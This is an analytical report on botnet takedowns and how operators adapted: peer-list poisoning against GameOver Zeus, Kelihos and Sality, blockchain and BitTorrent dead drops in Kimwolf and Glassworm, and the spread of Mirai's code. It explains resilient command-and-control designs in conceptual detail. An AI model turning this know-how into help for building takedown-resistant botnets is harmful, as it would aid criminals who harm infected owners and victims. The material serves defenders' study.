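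The researchers then built working prototypes of poisoning attacks and tested them on live botnets.

| Botnet | What defenders could change | Backup channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | The whole peer list at once | A built-in domain name | Easy to sinkhole |
| ZeroAccess | The whole list, in one or several messages | None found | Feasible, given time |
| GameOver Zeus | Up to 10 entries per message | A domain generation algorithm | Temporary success only |
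| Sality | One entry per address the defenders used | None | Very hard to sinkhole |

Sality's strength was a reputation score that each bot kept for its neighbours. The score rose when a neighbour answered correctly and fell when it did not, and a newcomer could replace only neighbours with low scores. The researchers' sinkholes earned high scores by following the protocol exactly, but removing established neighbours was much harder. The researchers found one flaw that let them corrupt those neighbours' entries in peer lists, but it worked only on super peers.

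ZeroAccess, by contrast, became easier to poison with its second version, released in early 2012. Bots running the first version accepted a peer list only after asking for one, but the second version accepted unrequested lists, which made poisoning "almost trivial". The operators had strengthened other defences, though, by doubling the length of the signing key and stopping defenders from replaying old orders.

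The evidence on partitioning is more limited. Rossow and colleagues preferred sinkholing because it gives defenders a record of infected machines and lets them change tactics later, whereas a partition is irreversible. They therefore tried partitioning only on single bots. Every attempt isolated the bot at first. Bots behind firewalls stayed isolated unless a backup channel reconnected them, but super peers soon recovered because other bots still had their addresses and contacted them.

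Every botnet proved vulnerable to at least one attack. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived P2P families despite being fairly easy to sinkhole. If defenders had been steadily removing the weaker designs, it should have been one of the first to go. Its survival suggests that nobody had yet made the effort to take it down, and that a botnet's age is a poor measure of how resilient its design is. Academics had published several detailed plans for tougher P2P botnets, but Rossow and colleagues knew of no real botnet that used them.

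### How Zeus became a P2P botnet

Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins, was first sold as a kit for about $4,000 (Andriesse, 2018, *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown*). Each buyer ran a separate botnet with its own central servers, which security researchers routinely tracked and blocked.

One criminal group had private versions of Zeus from September 2010, according to *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015), a talk by three people who worked on the eventual takedown. The group's software already had a domain generation algorithm (DGA) when the group added P2P on 11 September 2011. At first the bots also contacted an ordinary web server, at a page called gameover2.php. The group later used P2P as the main channel and kept the DGA as a fallback.

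Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues, in *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*, call the change an "apparent effort" to withstand routine blocking. Two facts support this explanation. The new design removed the servers that researchers had been blocking, and it took a great deal of work. However, the pressure came from years of routine blocking rather than one large police operation.

The group may have had business reasons too. On 19 September 2011, eight days after the upgrade, it opened a web panel where the people making fraudulent transfers could coordinate with those managing the receiving accounts. It had more than 20 affiliates, and according to eWEEK's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*, it rented out the botnet instead of selling the software. A group that runs one shared network for many customers has more to lose from a seizure than a kit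 buyer with a small botnet. The group also faced more competition from free copies of the old version, because somebody had leaked the source code in May 2011 (Stone-Gross, 2012, *The Lifecycle of Peer to Peer (Gameover) ZeuS*).

GameOver Zeus combined a P2P network with conventional servers. The bots passed each other new settings every day and a new version of the program every week. The operators appointed some bots as proxies to forward stolen data through further relays to the servers. Those servers could still be found, although bots never contacted them directly.

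### Two failed attacks and the operators' repairs

Home computers' IP addresses often change, so a GameOver Zeus bot updated its list of neighbours whenever a known neighbour appeared at a new address. It recognised neighbours by an identification number, which a defender could copy. On 27 April 2012 researchers began sending messages with real neighbours' identification numbers, and the bots replaced those neighbours' addresses with the addresses of sinkholes. The number of bots contacting a monitoring station run by CERT.pl, a Polish computer emergency team, soon fell sharply.

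The operators responded on 10 May by flooding the sinkholes with traffic and sending the bots an update that blocked several address ranges. The researchers kept contact with about 20% of the bots. The update could not reach some of these because they were behind firewalls and had only sinkholes on their peer lists.

For the next attack, the researchers shortened the lists instead of filling them with sinkholes. They replaced a few entries with sinkholes and corrupted the others, which the bots then deleted after three rounds of unanswered checks. This needed fewer servers and was harder for the operators to notice. It also required decoys to keep each list changing, because a list that stayed the same between two rounds could trigger the DGA.

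The researchers captured about 97% of the bots but still failed to take down the botnet. A bot that received no update for seven days tried a set of built-in addresses and then domains produced by its domain generation algorithm (DGA), from which it could download a new peer list. Stolen data also kept reaching the operators through the proxies.

This time the operators made each bot block any address that contacted it too often. Rossow and colleagues encountered this blocking in November 2012, so the second attack probably took place between May and November of that year. Andriesse calls the blocking an overreaction, because defenders could make a bot block a neighbour by sending it a burst of messages in that neighbour's name. This supports the expert who made the same complaint about the operators to Krebs on Security. In June 2013 the operators also changed the encryption, which caused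 trouble for researchers who kept changing their false identities.

This case provides some of the strongest evidence that operators learn from attacks. They made their first repair 13 days after the attack, their repairs countered the defenders' methods, and they could send new code to the bots every week. The operators learned from the failed attacks to protect their peer lists better, but those attacks did not produce the botnet's most important defence, the DGA. It defeated the second attack, and the group had been using it since before it adopted P2P.

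### Operation Tovar

The researchers had learned that attacking one part of the botnet at a time did not work. On 30 May 2014 the FBI, police in other countries, security companies and universities attacked all its parts at once in Operation Tovar.

According to Sandee and colleagues, poisoning the peer lists stopped the bots from exchanging updates. Each bot also kept a separate list of up to 20 proxies. Defenders could poison this list too, but a bot switched to a new proxy only when it could no longer reach its current one, so defenders needed internet providers to block the existing proxies.

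The DGA produced 1,000 names a week under six top-level domains. Registries pointed the names under .com, .net, .org, .biz and .info at the defenders' servers, some voluntarily and others under a court order. The American court had no power over the Russian .ru names, so it ordered internet providers to block connections to them. The DGA had rescued the botnet in 2012, but bots that fell back on it now received a new peer list from the defenders. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that tracks infected machines, recorded computers in many countries contacting its sinkholes through the DGA.

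The team also took the operators' servers offline, because the operators could otherwise have regained control in the first few hours, as CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) explains. The same court order covered CryptoLocker, which the group had spread through the botnet to encrypt victims' files for ransom. Timing mattered so much that a leak by the security company McAfee almost ruined the operation, according to Andriesse.

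Estimates of how many machines the operation isolated differ by a factor of ten. Five days after it, CrowdStrike estimated more than two million and called that a lower bound, while Andriesse puts the whole network at 200,000 bots. The 2013 study supports the smaller figure. Its sensor had counted about 140,000 different bots in a day, by identification number rather than address, though that was 18 months before Tovar. CrowdStrike warned that other researchers' monitoring tools and false peers had made the botnet hard to count.

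Prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, whom they identified as the leader, but did not catch him. Brett Stone-Gross, a researcher who had worked on the operation, told eWEEK that nothing stopped the group from building a new botnet from scratch.

In July 2014 security researchers reported a new strain built on GameOver Zeus's code. It had no P2P network and found its servers through a DGA, the kind of channel that the court had just helped to seize. This is evidence against the idea that takedowns always push operators towards stronger designs, which would predict a better P2P network than the original's. A likely reason for the change is that a P2P botnet needs a good number of super peers to work well, and anyone starting again with a handful of bots doesn't have them, whereas a DGA works from the first bot. The reports don't establish whether the original group built the new strain, so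 they are better evidence about what was worth building after Tovar than about what Bogachev had learned.

The old network did not recover. In 2018 Andriesse described it as "down for good" and called Tovar the first true takedown of a P2P botnet. The takedown took two years, two failed attempts and the cooperation of police, registries and internet providers. The operators gained practice from the failed attempts, but the defenders also learned which parts of the botnet they had to attack at the same time.

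### Kelihos and the disposable botnet

Kelihos's operators responded to takedowns very differently. Kelihos mainly sent spam, and researchers assume that it descended from Waledac, and Waledac from Storm. Waledac appeared in December 2008, and Conficker's author also distributed it. Microsoft obtained a court order against Waledac's domains in February 2010, and Kelihos appeared late that year.

Some defences improved from Storm to Waledac to Kelihos. Storm had weak encryption and no signatures, Waledac had strong encryption but no signatures, and Kelihos had both. But the peer lists were still easy to poison. A Kelihos bot preferred the most recently active neighbours and accepted new lists from anyone, so a defender could replace its entire list with a single message. The bots behind firewalls then picked up the false addresses from the super peers.

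Defenders sinkholed the first version of Kelihos in September 2011 and the second in March 2012. A new version followed each time, the second time in less than a day. Rossow and colleagues found that the third version used different encryption but effectively the same protocol, and they expected the same attack to work again. The operators often changed the encryption and details of the protocol, so defenders had to follow Kelihos closely, but the weakness remained.

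Andriesse called this a strategy of disposable botnets. Sality, Zeus and other malware already on many computers could install new programs for a customer. An operator who could buy thousands of new bots this way had little reason to spend months on a sturdier peer list. Andriesse concluded that takedowns of botnets like Kelihos could not last unless defenders first removed the malware that installed them.

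Kelihos is a case of displacement with very little learning. The takedowns of 2011 and 2012 did not lead its operators to build a stronger botnet, but they did not stop the spam either. An outsider who saw only that Kelihos kept coming back might have thought its design was more resilient than it was.

According to the Shadowserver Foundation, the US Department of Justice announced another takedown on 10 April 2017, together with the arrest of the suspected operator. CrowdStrike reports that defenders again manipulated the peer lists. The method still worked more than five years after the first sinkholing. The arrest was new, and it removed the person who might have bought the next set of bots. Because the arrest and the sinkholing happened at the same time, nobody can separate their effects.

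### Why Sality lasted

Sality began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied those files between computers through shared folders or USB sticks. It kept spreading without any work by the operator, who mainly used it to install other malware. Sality gained P2P control in early 2008. The operator had two separate P2P networks, known as versions 3 and 4, with different keys and incompatible protocols.

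Version 4 of Sality corrected a serious flaw in the way version 3 downloaded files, but it did not displace version 3. In November 2012, the sensor run by Rossow and colleagues counted 95,809 addresses for version 4 in a day and almost ten times as many for version 3. Both networks were still running in August 2026. If botnets evolved as the antibiotic comparison suggests, the corrected version should have replaced the flawed one.

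CrowdStrike's explanation is that the operator had no practical way to update Sality. Bots could download and run other programs, but the virus itself was embedded in the infected files. A new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, and would have split the botnet instead of upgrading it. The existence of two networks supports this account. Without updates, any weakness that defenders found in the protocol would remain. GameOver Zeus's operators could answer an attack in 13 days because they could replace the code on their bots, which Sality's operator had no practical way to do.

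Sality lasted so long partly because it used reputation scores and had no central server, and probably also because it kept a low profile. For about eight years its main payload was EggJagger, a program that watched for cryptocurrency addresses copied to the clipboard and replaced them with the operator's. CrowdStrike estimates that EggJagger stole at least $150,000. GameOver Zeus caused far greater losses by emptying company bank accounts, so police had less reason to act quickly against Sality. The operator did occasionally draw attention in other ways, as on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the bots flooded a web forum where people in Kharkiv were discussing the attack.

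### The operation of August 2026

European police had worked on Sality since 2017, according to Europol, cited in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026). On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners acted against both networks.

The defenders could join the botnet because Sality did not authenticate its peers. A bot accepted any publicly reachable machine that answered in the correct form. The operators' signatures still protected the files that Sality installed, so the defenders could not order the bots to remove the malware and had to work through the peer lists instead.

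Every 40 minutes, each bot checked whether the super peers on its list were still there. CrowdStrike targeted the super peers first because the botnet could not relay orders without them. It used the checks to invalidate the entries for real super peers, then added its own sinkholes to the emptied lists. It has not published the exact messages it used.

The bots behind firewalls were harder because nobody could contact them from outside, so the defenders waited for them to make contact. When one of these bots contacted a sinkhole during its normal checks, the sinkhole emptied the bot's list of neighbours, leaving it no route back to the operator. In 2013, Rossow and colleagues could not remove established neighbours from such bots. The protocol had not changed since, so the defenders must have found a better way to attack it. Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, who also worked on the 2013 study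 and on Tovar, told Reuters that this was the most complex botnet takeover the company had carried out, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

Isolating the bots from each other was not quite enough, because their orders were lists of web addresses from which to download malware, and a bot that already had a list could keep using it. American authorities therefore seized Sality's domains in the United States, while authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against other domains in Europe, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

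Sality's purpose was to install other programs, and the 2013 study had identified a further risk that one of those programs might be able to reconnect a bot to its operator. CrowdStrike says malware already on the machines remains active and owners need to remove it, so copies of EggJagger may still be redirecting payments. Shadowserver is working with internet providers and national response teams to find and warn the owners.

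### Fifteen thousand machines or eleven million

Reports of the operation use different measures of Sality's size. CrowdStrike cut off a little over 15,000 infected machines. Europol put the botnet's peak at up to a million machines and linked more than 11 million different internet addresses to it over its lifetime, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Kapko's article reports the last figure as 11 million infected devices.

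As the Conficker counts showed, the number of IP addresses is a poor estimate of the number of infected machines, and it becomes less accurate over longer periods. When Rossow and colleagues tracked GameOver Zeus bots by ID number, 19% used more than one address within 24 hours. Over 23 years, one infected computer could use dozens of addresses. Several machines can also share one address, so the number of devices could be higher or lower than 11 million, but nobody has counted them.

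The figures also show that Sality had almost disappeared before anyone took it down. In November 2012 the two networks together had about a million addresses in a day, and 15,000 is a small fraction of that, even allowing for the difference between addresses and machines. No published takedown explains the decline, so the most likely cause is that people cleaned or replaced old Windows computers faster than the virus could infect new ones. The 2026 operation ended the operator's control over what was left, but it did not cause the earlier decline of about 98%.

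The operation may have permanently disabled the old Sality networks, but it doesn't rule out a new one. Kapko reports CrowdStrike's view that the operation could not be reversed, which is plausible for the old networks because an isolated bot has no backup channel and the operator can't give it one. But police announced no arrests and did not name the operator, who CrowdStrike believes works from Bashkortostan in Russia. Two days after the operation, The Record noted that it was not clear whether the operator would try to build a replacement. That would mean writing new malware and infecting computers again, but the operator could choose a protocol that can be updated.

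## C2 addresses stored on blockchains and public services: Kimwolf and Glassworm

Peer-to-peer control is hard to build. For an operator who fears losing a domain, it is easier to keep an ordinary server and change how the bots find it. In a dead drop, the operator posts the server's current address in a public place, where the bots read it. After losing a server, the operator posts the new one's address in the same place. A domain name can also direct bots to a new server, but a registrar or registry can take the domain away.

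The operators of two recent botnets, Kimwolf and Glassworm, stored the addresses of their control servers where no registrar could delete them. Kimwolf's operators did so during a series of takedowns. Glassworm's operators had more than one dead drop before the first known attack on its control channels.

### What a blockchain record adds and what it exposes

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many independent computers copy and check, so nobody can delete an entry. Users of the Solana blockchain can attach a short memo to a transaction, and Ethereum users can register a name with the Ethereum Name Service (ENS) and store text under it. Each account, or wallet, has a private key, and only someone with that key can post from the wallet or change the text under its name.

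The operator therefore has to give the bots only one fixed place to check, and can change the server's address with one transaction. Glassworm, which infects software developers' computers through doctored code-editor extensions, gets its C2 addresses this way. The campaign went quiet for a few weeks after the security company Koi Security exposed it in October 2025. On 22 November the same Solana wallet posted a new C2 address, and within days malicious extensions were appearing again. *GlassWASM* (Edwards, 2026) cites a count of about 50 such updates over the whole campaign.

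But defenders can read the ledger too. Edwards, a researcher at the security company Socket, sent the blockchain the same query that one piece of malware used and got back the wallet's past memos with their dates. The security company Checkmarx tied 13 malicious extensions to earlier Glassworm attacks because one of the extensions used a wallet address already seen in those attacks. Defenders can see each new server address as soon as the bots do and can then ask the hosting company to shut down the server, though they can't compute the address in advance the way they can with generated domain names.

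Bots also need a way to reach the blockchain. A television box does not store a copy of Ethereum, so it has to query a gateway, a web server that returns data from the ledger. Companies run public gateways for legitimate software, and bots use them for free. A gateway can reject requests, and the malware that Edwards analysed contained code to handle rejections for sending too many.

### Kimwolf in December 2025

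Kimwolf runs mainly on Android TV boxes in people's homes. Nearly all its commands are for relaying other people's internet traffic through the boxes, a service that operators can sell. The rest launch denial-of-service attacks, using a command format inherited from the older Mirai botnet. *Kimwolf Exposed*, a report by the Chinese security company QiAnXin's research lab, XLab, describes the takedowns and the operators' responses, with dates.

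XLab found a C2 domain in Kimwolf's code, registered it before the operators did, and took it over on 1 December 2025. XLab could count the bots that connected but could not command them, because the bots checked digital signatures, as Conficker's had.

On 4 December an unknown party disabled one of the operators' domains. By 6 December XLab had captured a new sample with six new domains. Somebody disabled a new domain on 10 December, and the next day XLab found a sample with another, although the server behind it was not yet accepting connections. On 12 December the operators moved to the Ethereum Name Service (ENS). They stored the server's address, in disguised form, as text under an Ethereum name, and boasted, "we have 100s of servers keep trying LOL!"

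The new domains of 6 and 11 December show only that the operators could replace names quickly, since these domains repeated the design that had just failed. The move to ENS was a redesign, and there is good evidence that the takedowns caused it. It came two days after the second dated takedown and removed the dependence on registrars that both takedowns had exploited. XLab also attributes the move to the takedowns.

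The redesign was not difficult, however, because the technique was already known as EtherHiding and Glassworm's operators had been using a blockchain since at least October. The takedowns therefore led one group to adopt an existing design, which is a smaller effect than causing its invention.

Some of Kimwolf's earlier features had causes other than takedowns. XLab suspects that the group developed Kimwolf because security products had become good at recognising its earlier botnet, Aisuru. Kimwolf's bots encrypted their domain lookups, and from version 5 they disguised the server addresses the lookups returned. XLab was already capturing version 5 in November, before the dated takedowns. These features hide the botnet from people looking for it, but they do not help it survive losing a domain.

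The operators had a financial reason to keep rebuilding. XLab estimates that a single bandwidth-sharing program installed alongside Kimwolf could earn them $88,200 a month. This is a rough figure based on the program's advertised rates and 1.8 million devices, not on recorded income.

Sources disagree about how many takedowns there were. XLab counts at least three by unknown parties but gives dates for only two in its timeline. The Hacker News, summarising XLab's report, places all three in December. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says takedowns disrupted the botnet twice that month. The third may be one that XLab knew of but did not date.

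### Why XLab's bot counts rose and fell

XLab's domain received connections from about 1.36 million internet addresses on 3 December, 1.83 million on 4 December, and around 200,000 a day later in the month. If these figures measured the botnet's size, Kimwolf would have grown by a third on the day of a takedown and then lost almost nine-tenths of its bots.

XLab gives a different explanation. When the operators' domain stopped working on 4 December, bots that had been using it tried others on their lists, including XLab's. The takedown let XLab see more of the botnet but didn't make it bigger. The operators then replaced the list of domains in the malware, and XLab could no longer see the bots that received the new list.

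Some of the later fall may have been real, since the operators lost control of any bot that could not reach any of its servers, until it found another. XLab's figures don't distinguish these bots from those that had only stopped contacting XLab, and they count internet addresses, not devices. XLab still thought more than 1.8 million devices were infected, because it controlled only some of the domains and many boxes were switched off at any given time.

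This complicates measuring a takedown with a sinkhole, because the sinkhole's count falls in much the same way whether operators move their bots to a new control channel or owners clean their machines.

### The Tor backup in version 7

Unit 42 found version 7 of Kimwolf on 3 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the move to ENS. If a bot running this version could not get an address from ENS, it tried a server on Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to hide a server's location. A Tor server's address comes from a cryptographic key, so no registrar controls it. The bots also sent their traffic through a separate program on the device, and the operators could update that program without replacing the rest of the malware.

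According to Unit 42, the developers added the Tor backup as a direct response to the December takedowns. The feature's timing and purpose support this. But the takedowns had disabled ordinary domains, a problem ENS already dealt with, and neither XLab nor Unit 42 reports an attack on the Ethereum record. The Tor backup protected against a loss the operators had not yet suffered, which suggests that they had also begun to plan for future takedowns.

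Nobody can block the ENS record itself, but version 7 of Kimwolf reached it through five public gateways, which it tried in random order. The companies running these gateways could in principle refuse requests about Kimwolf's name while still serving everyone else, although XLab wrote that nobody could block the ENS channel. Unit 42 does not report that anyone asked them to. It advises organisations to watch for unexpected traffic to the gateways from devices such as TV boxes instead of blocking services that have legitimate users.

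Two samples contained a sixth gateway, which Unit 42 believes with moderate confidence belonged to the operators. It ran on one cheap rented server that hosted nothing else. A private gateway would have protected the operators if the public ones refused to serve them, but it needed a domain name and a hosting company, and defenders know how to deal with both. The gateway's domain dates from December 2023, two years before the takedowns, so it can't have been registered in response to them.

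The C2 servers were also still ordinary machines. Unit 42 noticed that several of them presented the same identifying key to anyone who tried to log in. A search for that key found 22 addresses, all on one network in Saint Petersburg, that had appeared between 18 December and 31 January. Once investigators have located a server, neither ENS nor Tor protects it from seizure, and in March 2026 American authorities and their partners seized C2 infrastructure used by Kimwolf and three other botnets.

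### Glassworm's four channels

Glassworm's operators wanted developers' computers because a developer's passwords give access to software that other people install. According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*, they had targeted developers since at least early 2025. They published doctored extensions and software packages, then used stolen passwords to put malicious code into more than 300 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

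Glassworm already used a blockchain for C2, with Google Calendar as a backup, when Koi Security exposed it in October 2025. By May 2026 it had four C2 channels. SecurityWeek's *GlassWorm Botnet Disrupted* describes Solana as the main one and the others as backups.

| Channel | What the malware read | Where defenders could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Solana blockchain | A memo attached to a transaction | The wallet's private key, or the gateways |
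| BitTorrent's shared directory | Settings stored under a fixed public key | The computers that answer lookups |
| Google Calendar | The title of an event | Google |
| Rented servers | Instructions and programs sent directly | The hosting companies |

The file-sharing network BitTorrent spreads its directory, called a distributed hash table, over its users' computers, so there is no central server to seize. But Google can delete a Google Calendar entry, so a dead drop there is useful mainly because it is free and the traffic looks normal.

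The early backup cannot have been a response to the May 2026 takedown. CrowdStrike thinks the operators built the whole system to survive takedowns, and other botnets' losses were public knowledge by then. The operators probably learned from those losses, but the only evidence for this is the design itself, since no operator has explained it. Stealth is another possible motive, which explains the choice of public services quite well but is a weaker reason for maintaining several separate routes to the same servers.

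Before May 2026, defenders had mostly attacked the way Glassworm spread. Security Point Break's *GlassWorm is Back as GlassWASM, Hiding in Open VSX Extensions* (2026) reports that the Eclipse Foundation, which runs the Open VSX extension store, cancelled leaked publishing credentials and added automatic checks for malicious code. Glassworm's operators changed the parts that defenders were attacking. Their first extensions hid code in invisible characters. After Koi Security described this trick, the operators switched to compiled programs, which are harder to inspect, in the November wave, and later changed programming language again. They kept using the same Solana wallet throughout, since nobody had yet taken it from them.

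### How CrowdStrike cut all four at once

On 26 May 2026, at 14:00 UTC, CrowdStrike disrupted all four of Glassworm's channels at once, with help from Google and the Shadowserver Foundation. Some earlier reports had called Glassworm's infrastructure unkillable. In CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike disrupts Glassworm botnet that preyed on open-source supply chain*, Shadowserver's chief executive said CrowdStrike did most of the work.

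CrowdStrike acted on all the channels at once because the operators could have used any channel left running to rebuild the others. GameOver Zeus had recovered in a similar way in 2012, through a backup that defenders had neglected. CrowdStrike presents the operation as evidence that defenders can act without waiting years for the courts.

CrowdStrike has not fully explained how it cut the two channels that had no owner. iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* reports that CrowdStrike described a "takeover" of several Solana wallets, but does not establish whether it obtained their private keys. For the BitTorrent directory, iTnews thinks CrowdStrike used an eclipse attack, in which defenders surround part of a network with their own computers so that lookups reach only those. This would resemble the peer-list poisoning used against Sality. CrowdStrike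 declined to give details.

After the operation, infected machines began contacting an address run by CrowdStrike, so their owners can find infections by searching network logs for it. CrowdStrike may have gained the ability to post from the wallets, which would explain the change. It could not have deleted the old memos, but it could have posted a newer one with its own address, and the bots would have followed it just as they follow the operator's memos to a replacement server.

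The extent to which other defenders could repeat this depends on the missing details. If CrowdStrike obtained the private keys because the operators were careless, a more careful group could keep its keys safe. If CrowdStrike instead worked through the gateways or the structure of the BitTorrent directory, other botnets with the same design have the same weakness.

The takedown was still only a partial disruption, because the operators remained free and the malware stayed on the machines. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that the aim was to make the operators spend time and money on rebuilding, and conceded that this might not eliminate them. They could also keep using the passwords they had already stolen until the owners changed them.

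### Signs of a return

Two weeks later, on 9 and 10 June, one account uploaded malicious copies of two real extensions to Open VSX. The original developers had not updated either extension for years. The malware read its C2 address from Solana memos in the same format as Glassworm's. Edwards named it GlassWASM and attributed it to Glassworm's developer with medium confidence. Security Point Break more cautiously described it as the same operation "or something built from its parts".

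The dates make it doubtful that GlassWASM was a redesign prompted by the takedown. Its wallet did not appear in earlier reports on Glassworm, and the wallet's first memo dates from 23 May, three days before CrowdStrike acted, so whoever ran GlassWASM had started preparing while Glassworm's channels still worked. It could have been a reserve, a parallel project or another group's copy. Its new packaging made the code harder to inspect, which fits the operators' long effort to get past the extension stores better than a response to losing their C2 channels.

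GlassWASM also looked less resilient than Glassworm. Edwards found one wallet and no backup channel in the code. Later stages of the malware might have added backup channels, as Glassworm's remote-access program did with BitTorrent, but the server was not delivering any later stages when Edwards examined it. Open VSX removed both extensions soon after Socket reported them.

*Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) reported on 2 October that Socket had found two more malicious extensions, this time colour themes for a code editor. They belonged to a group of extensions linked to Glassworm, with thousands of installations across Open VSX and Microsoft's store. Such totals can overstate the number of victims because, according to the Eclipse Foundation's head of security, Glassworm's operators had earlier used automated downloads to make their extensions look popular.

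Neither of Socket's findings shows that the operators regained the machines they lost in May. An operator who can still get a doctored extension into a store can infect new victims and set up a new wallet, building another botnet without recovering the old one.

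## Shared code and vacated devices: Mirai and its descendants

Operators can build a botnet without writing their own malware. Since September 2016, anyone has been able to download Mirai, a program that took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers. Several of the largest botnets of recent years grew out of its code, and their operators compete for the same poorly protected devices. When a takedown removes one botnet, a rival can therefore take over its devices and grow without any improvement in design.

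### How Mirai spread

Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016. Each bot probed random internet addresses for devices that accepted Telnet, an old method of remote login. When a device answered, the bot tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords, picked at random from a built-in list of 62. Many of these were factory settings that owners had never changed. If a pair worked, the bot sent it and the device's address to a server. A separate program then logged in, identified the kind of system the device ran and installed a matching version of the malware.

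*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) measured this growth by monitoring a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that Mirai's random probes regularly hit. The probes were recognisable because each repeated the target's address in a field that normally holds a random number. Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. It had between 200,000 and 300,000 bots in September, peaked briefly at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. These figures count devices scanning at a given hour. Over seven months the probes came from 55.4 million addresses, about ninety times the peak.

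Mirai's design was not advanced. An older program, BASHLITE, had already infected devices by guessing default passwords, though it used a shorter password list and scanned more slowly. Mirai's bots found their operator through ordinary domain names. The malware did not survive a restart, but the device kept the same password, so another bot could infect it again. While running, Mirai tried to keep rivals off the device by shutting down the programs that accept remote logins and any other malware it recognised.

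The bots mainly carried out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. In September 2016, Mirai flooded the website of security journalist Brian Krebs with 620 gigabits of traffic per second and kept it offline for nearly four days.

### Why arrests could not stop it

On 30 September 2016, nine days after the peak of that attack, Mirai's author published the source code on a hacking forum. According to SecurityWeek, the author claimed to have infected as many as 380,000 devices but said the number had started to fall once Mirai was in the news. No takedown had occurred, but the publicity and the resulting clean-up may have encouraged the release. Publication may also have protected the author, because having a copy of the code was no longer strong evidence of having written it.

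The network company Level 3 found that the number of Mirai bots more than doubled after the release, to nearly 500,000, and that the bots belonged to several new botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues later traced the control servers named in over a thousand samples and sorted them into 33 groups that shared no domains or addresses. They could not show that each group had a different operator, but there were clearly many operators. By mid-October two newer groups had overtaken the original botnet.

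On 21 October, one of the newcomers attacked Dyn, a company that ran domain name services for other businesses. Greenberg, in *The Mirai Confessions*, describes a morning when Twitter and the websites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and CNN were unreachable. The best-known Mirai attack therefore seems to have come from a botnet that was very small or did not exist when the code was published.

In February 2017 police arrested a man suspected of an attack that had disrupted the German provider Deutsche Telekom, and that December Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in the United States. But nobody could withdraw the code, and a beginner could use it to start another botnet with a rented server. GameOver Zeus was one network run by one group, so isolating its bots ended it. Each copy of Mirai had its own servers and operator, so an arrest affected only that operator's botnet. By 2018 Liu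 and Wang had analysed more than 32,000 samples in *Tracking Mirai variants*.

An arrest did little to stop the reuse of code from fBot, a Mirai variant also called Satori. In 2020, authorities in Northern Ireland charged a 20-year-old man with operating fBot. Rapper Bot, which American prosecutors date to 2021 at the latest, borrowed much of fBot's code, according to court documents cited by KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

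### What the descendants changed

Most changes helped operators capture more devices or attack in more ways. Antonakakis and colleagues found 48 different password lists in their samples, with 371 passwords in total. From 26 November 2016, one variant used a flaw in the system internet providers use to manage their customers' routers, instead of relying on passwords, and this produced the peak of 600,000 infected devices. Deutsche Telekom patched its routers soon afterwards and the number fell again. Liu and Wang describe malware developers who kept adding ways to break in and new kinds of attack.

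Only a few changes made the botnets harder to take down. The variant that used the router flaw also added a domain generation algorithm (DGA), and some later variants hid their server addresses. But resilient control channels spread more slowly than new break-in methods, which suggests that takedowns were not the main pressure on these operators. In 2025, Rapper Bot still had a control server at an internet provider in Arizona, and investigators learned from PayPal who paid for it.

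Its operators had nevertheless learned from other people's arrests. In messages quoted in the criminal complaint, the man accused of running Rapper Bot and his partner discussed how to avoid the attention that was bringing down their competitors. They kept the botnet small enough to escape notice, limited most customers to 60-second attacks and barred attacks on Krebs's website. They did this without redesigning the botnet, and some of these changes reduced the harm to victims, although customers who paid more could still buy longer attacks.

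Competition between botnets also shaped the malware. Many botnets delete their own program file after starting, and competitors use that behavior to find and kill them. XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* describes how Aisuru, a botnet built on Mirai's code that XLab first reported in August 2024, avoids this. It leaves its file in place under an innocent name, loads software libraries that such malware doesn't normally use, and uses a name like "telnetd" in the device's list of running programs. These measures help Aisuru keep devices that other botnets try to take over, but they would not help against a court order.

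### Hajime and Mozi: peer-to-peer control without a known takedown

Two botnets that infected the same sorts of devices as Mirai used a peer-to-peer (P2P) design. Researchers found one of them, Hajime, in October 2016, within days of the release of Mirai's code. Like Mirai, it guessed default passwords, but it wasn't a copy. Its bots exchanged settings and updates through BitTorrent's shared directory, which Glassworm's operators later used as a backup. In a message left on infected devices, Hajime's unknown author claimed to be securing them, and researchers who followed the botnet in its first years saw no attacks from it. There had been no known takedown of a Mirai botnet by the time Hajime was found, so its design can't have been a response to one.

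Mozi appeared in September 2019 and shared code with Mirai and other malware, according to Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet*. Microsoft's *How to proactively defend against Mozi IoT botnet* (2021) describes a peer-to-peer network, similar to BitTorrent's, that spread through weak Telnet passwords and nearly a dozen unpatched flaws. By 2019 defenders had disrupted several botnets of internet of things (IoT) devices, such as cameras and routers, so Mozi's creators could have learned from other operators' losses. But they aren't known to have had a botnet of their own taken down before they chose this design, and Hajime had already provided a model for it.

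The Record reports that Chinese police arrested Mozi's creators in 2021, but the botnet ran for two more years. Its bots could find new victims and pass on settings without anybody in charge. Its activity collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August.

Researchers at the security company ESET reported on its site WeLiveSecurity that they had discovered the cause in September. Somebody had sent Mozi's bots a settings file eight times, each time instructing them to download an update. The update stopped the original malware, took its place on the device, switched off remote-login services and blocked several network ports. The bots accepted it because it was signed with the correct private key.

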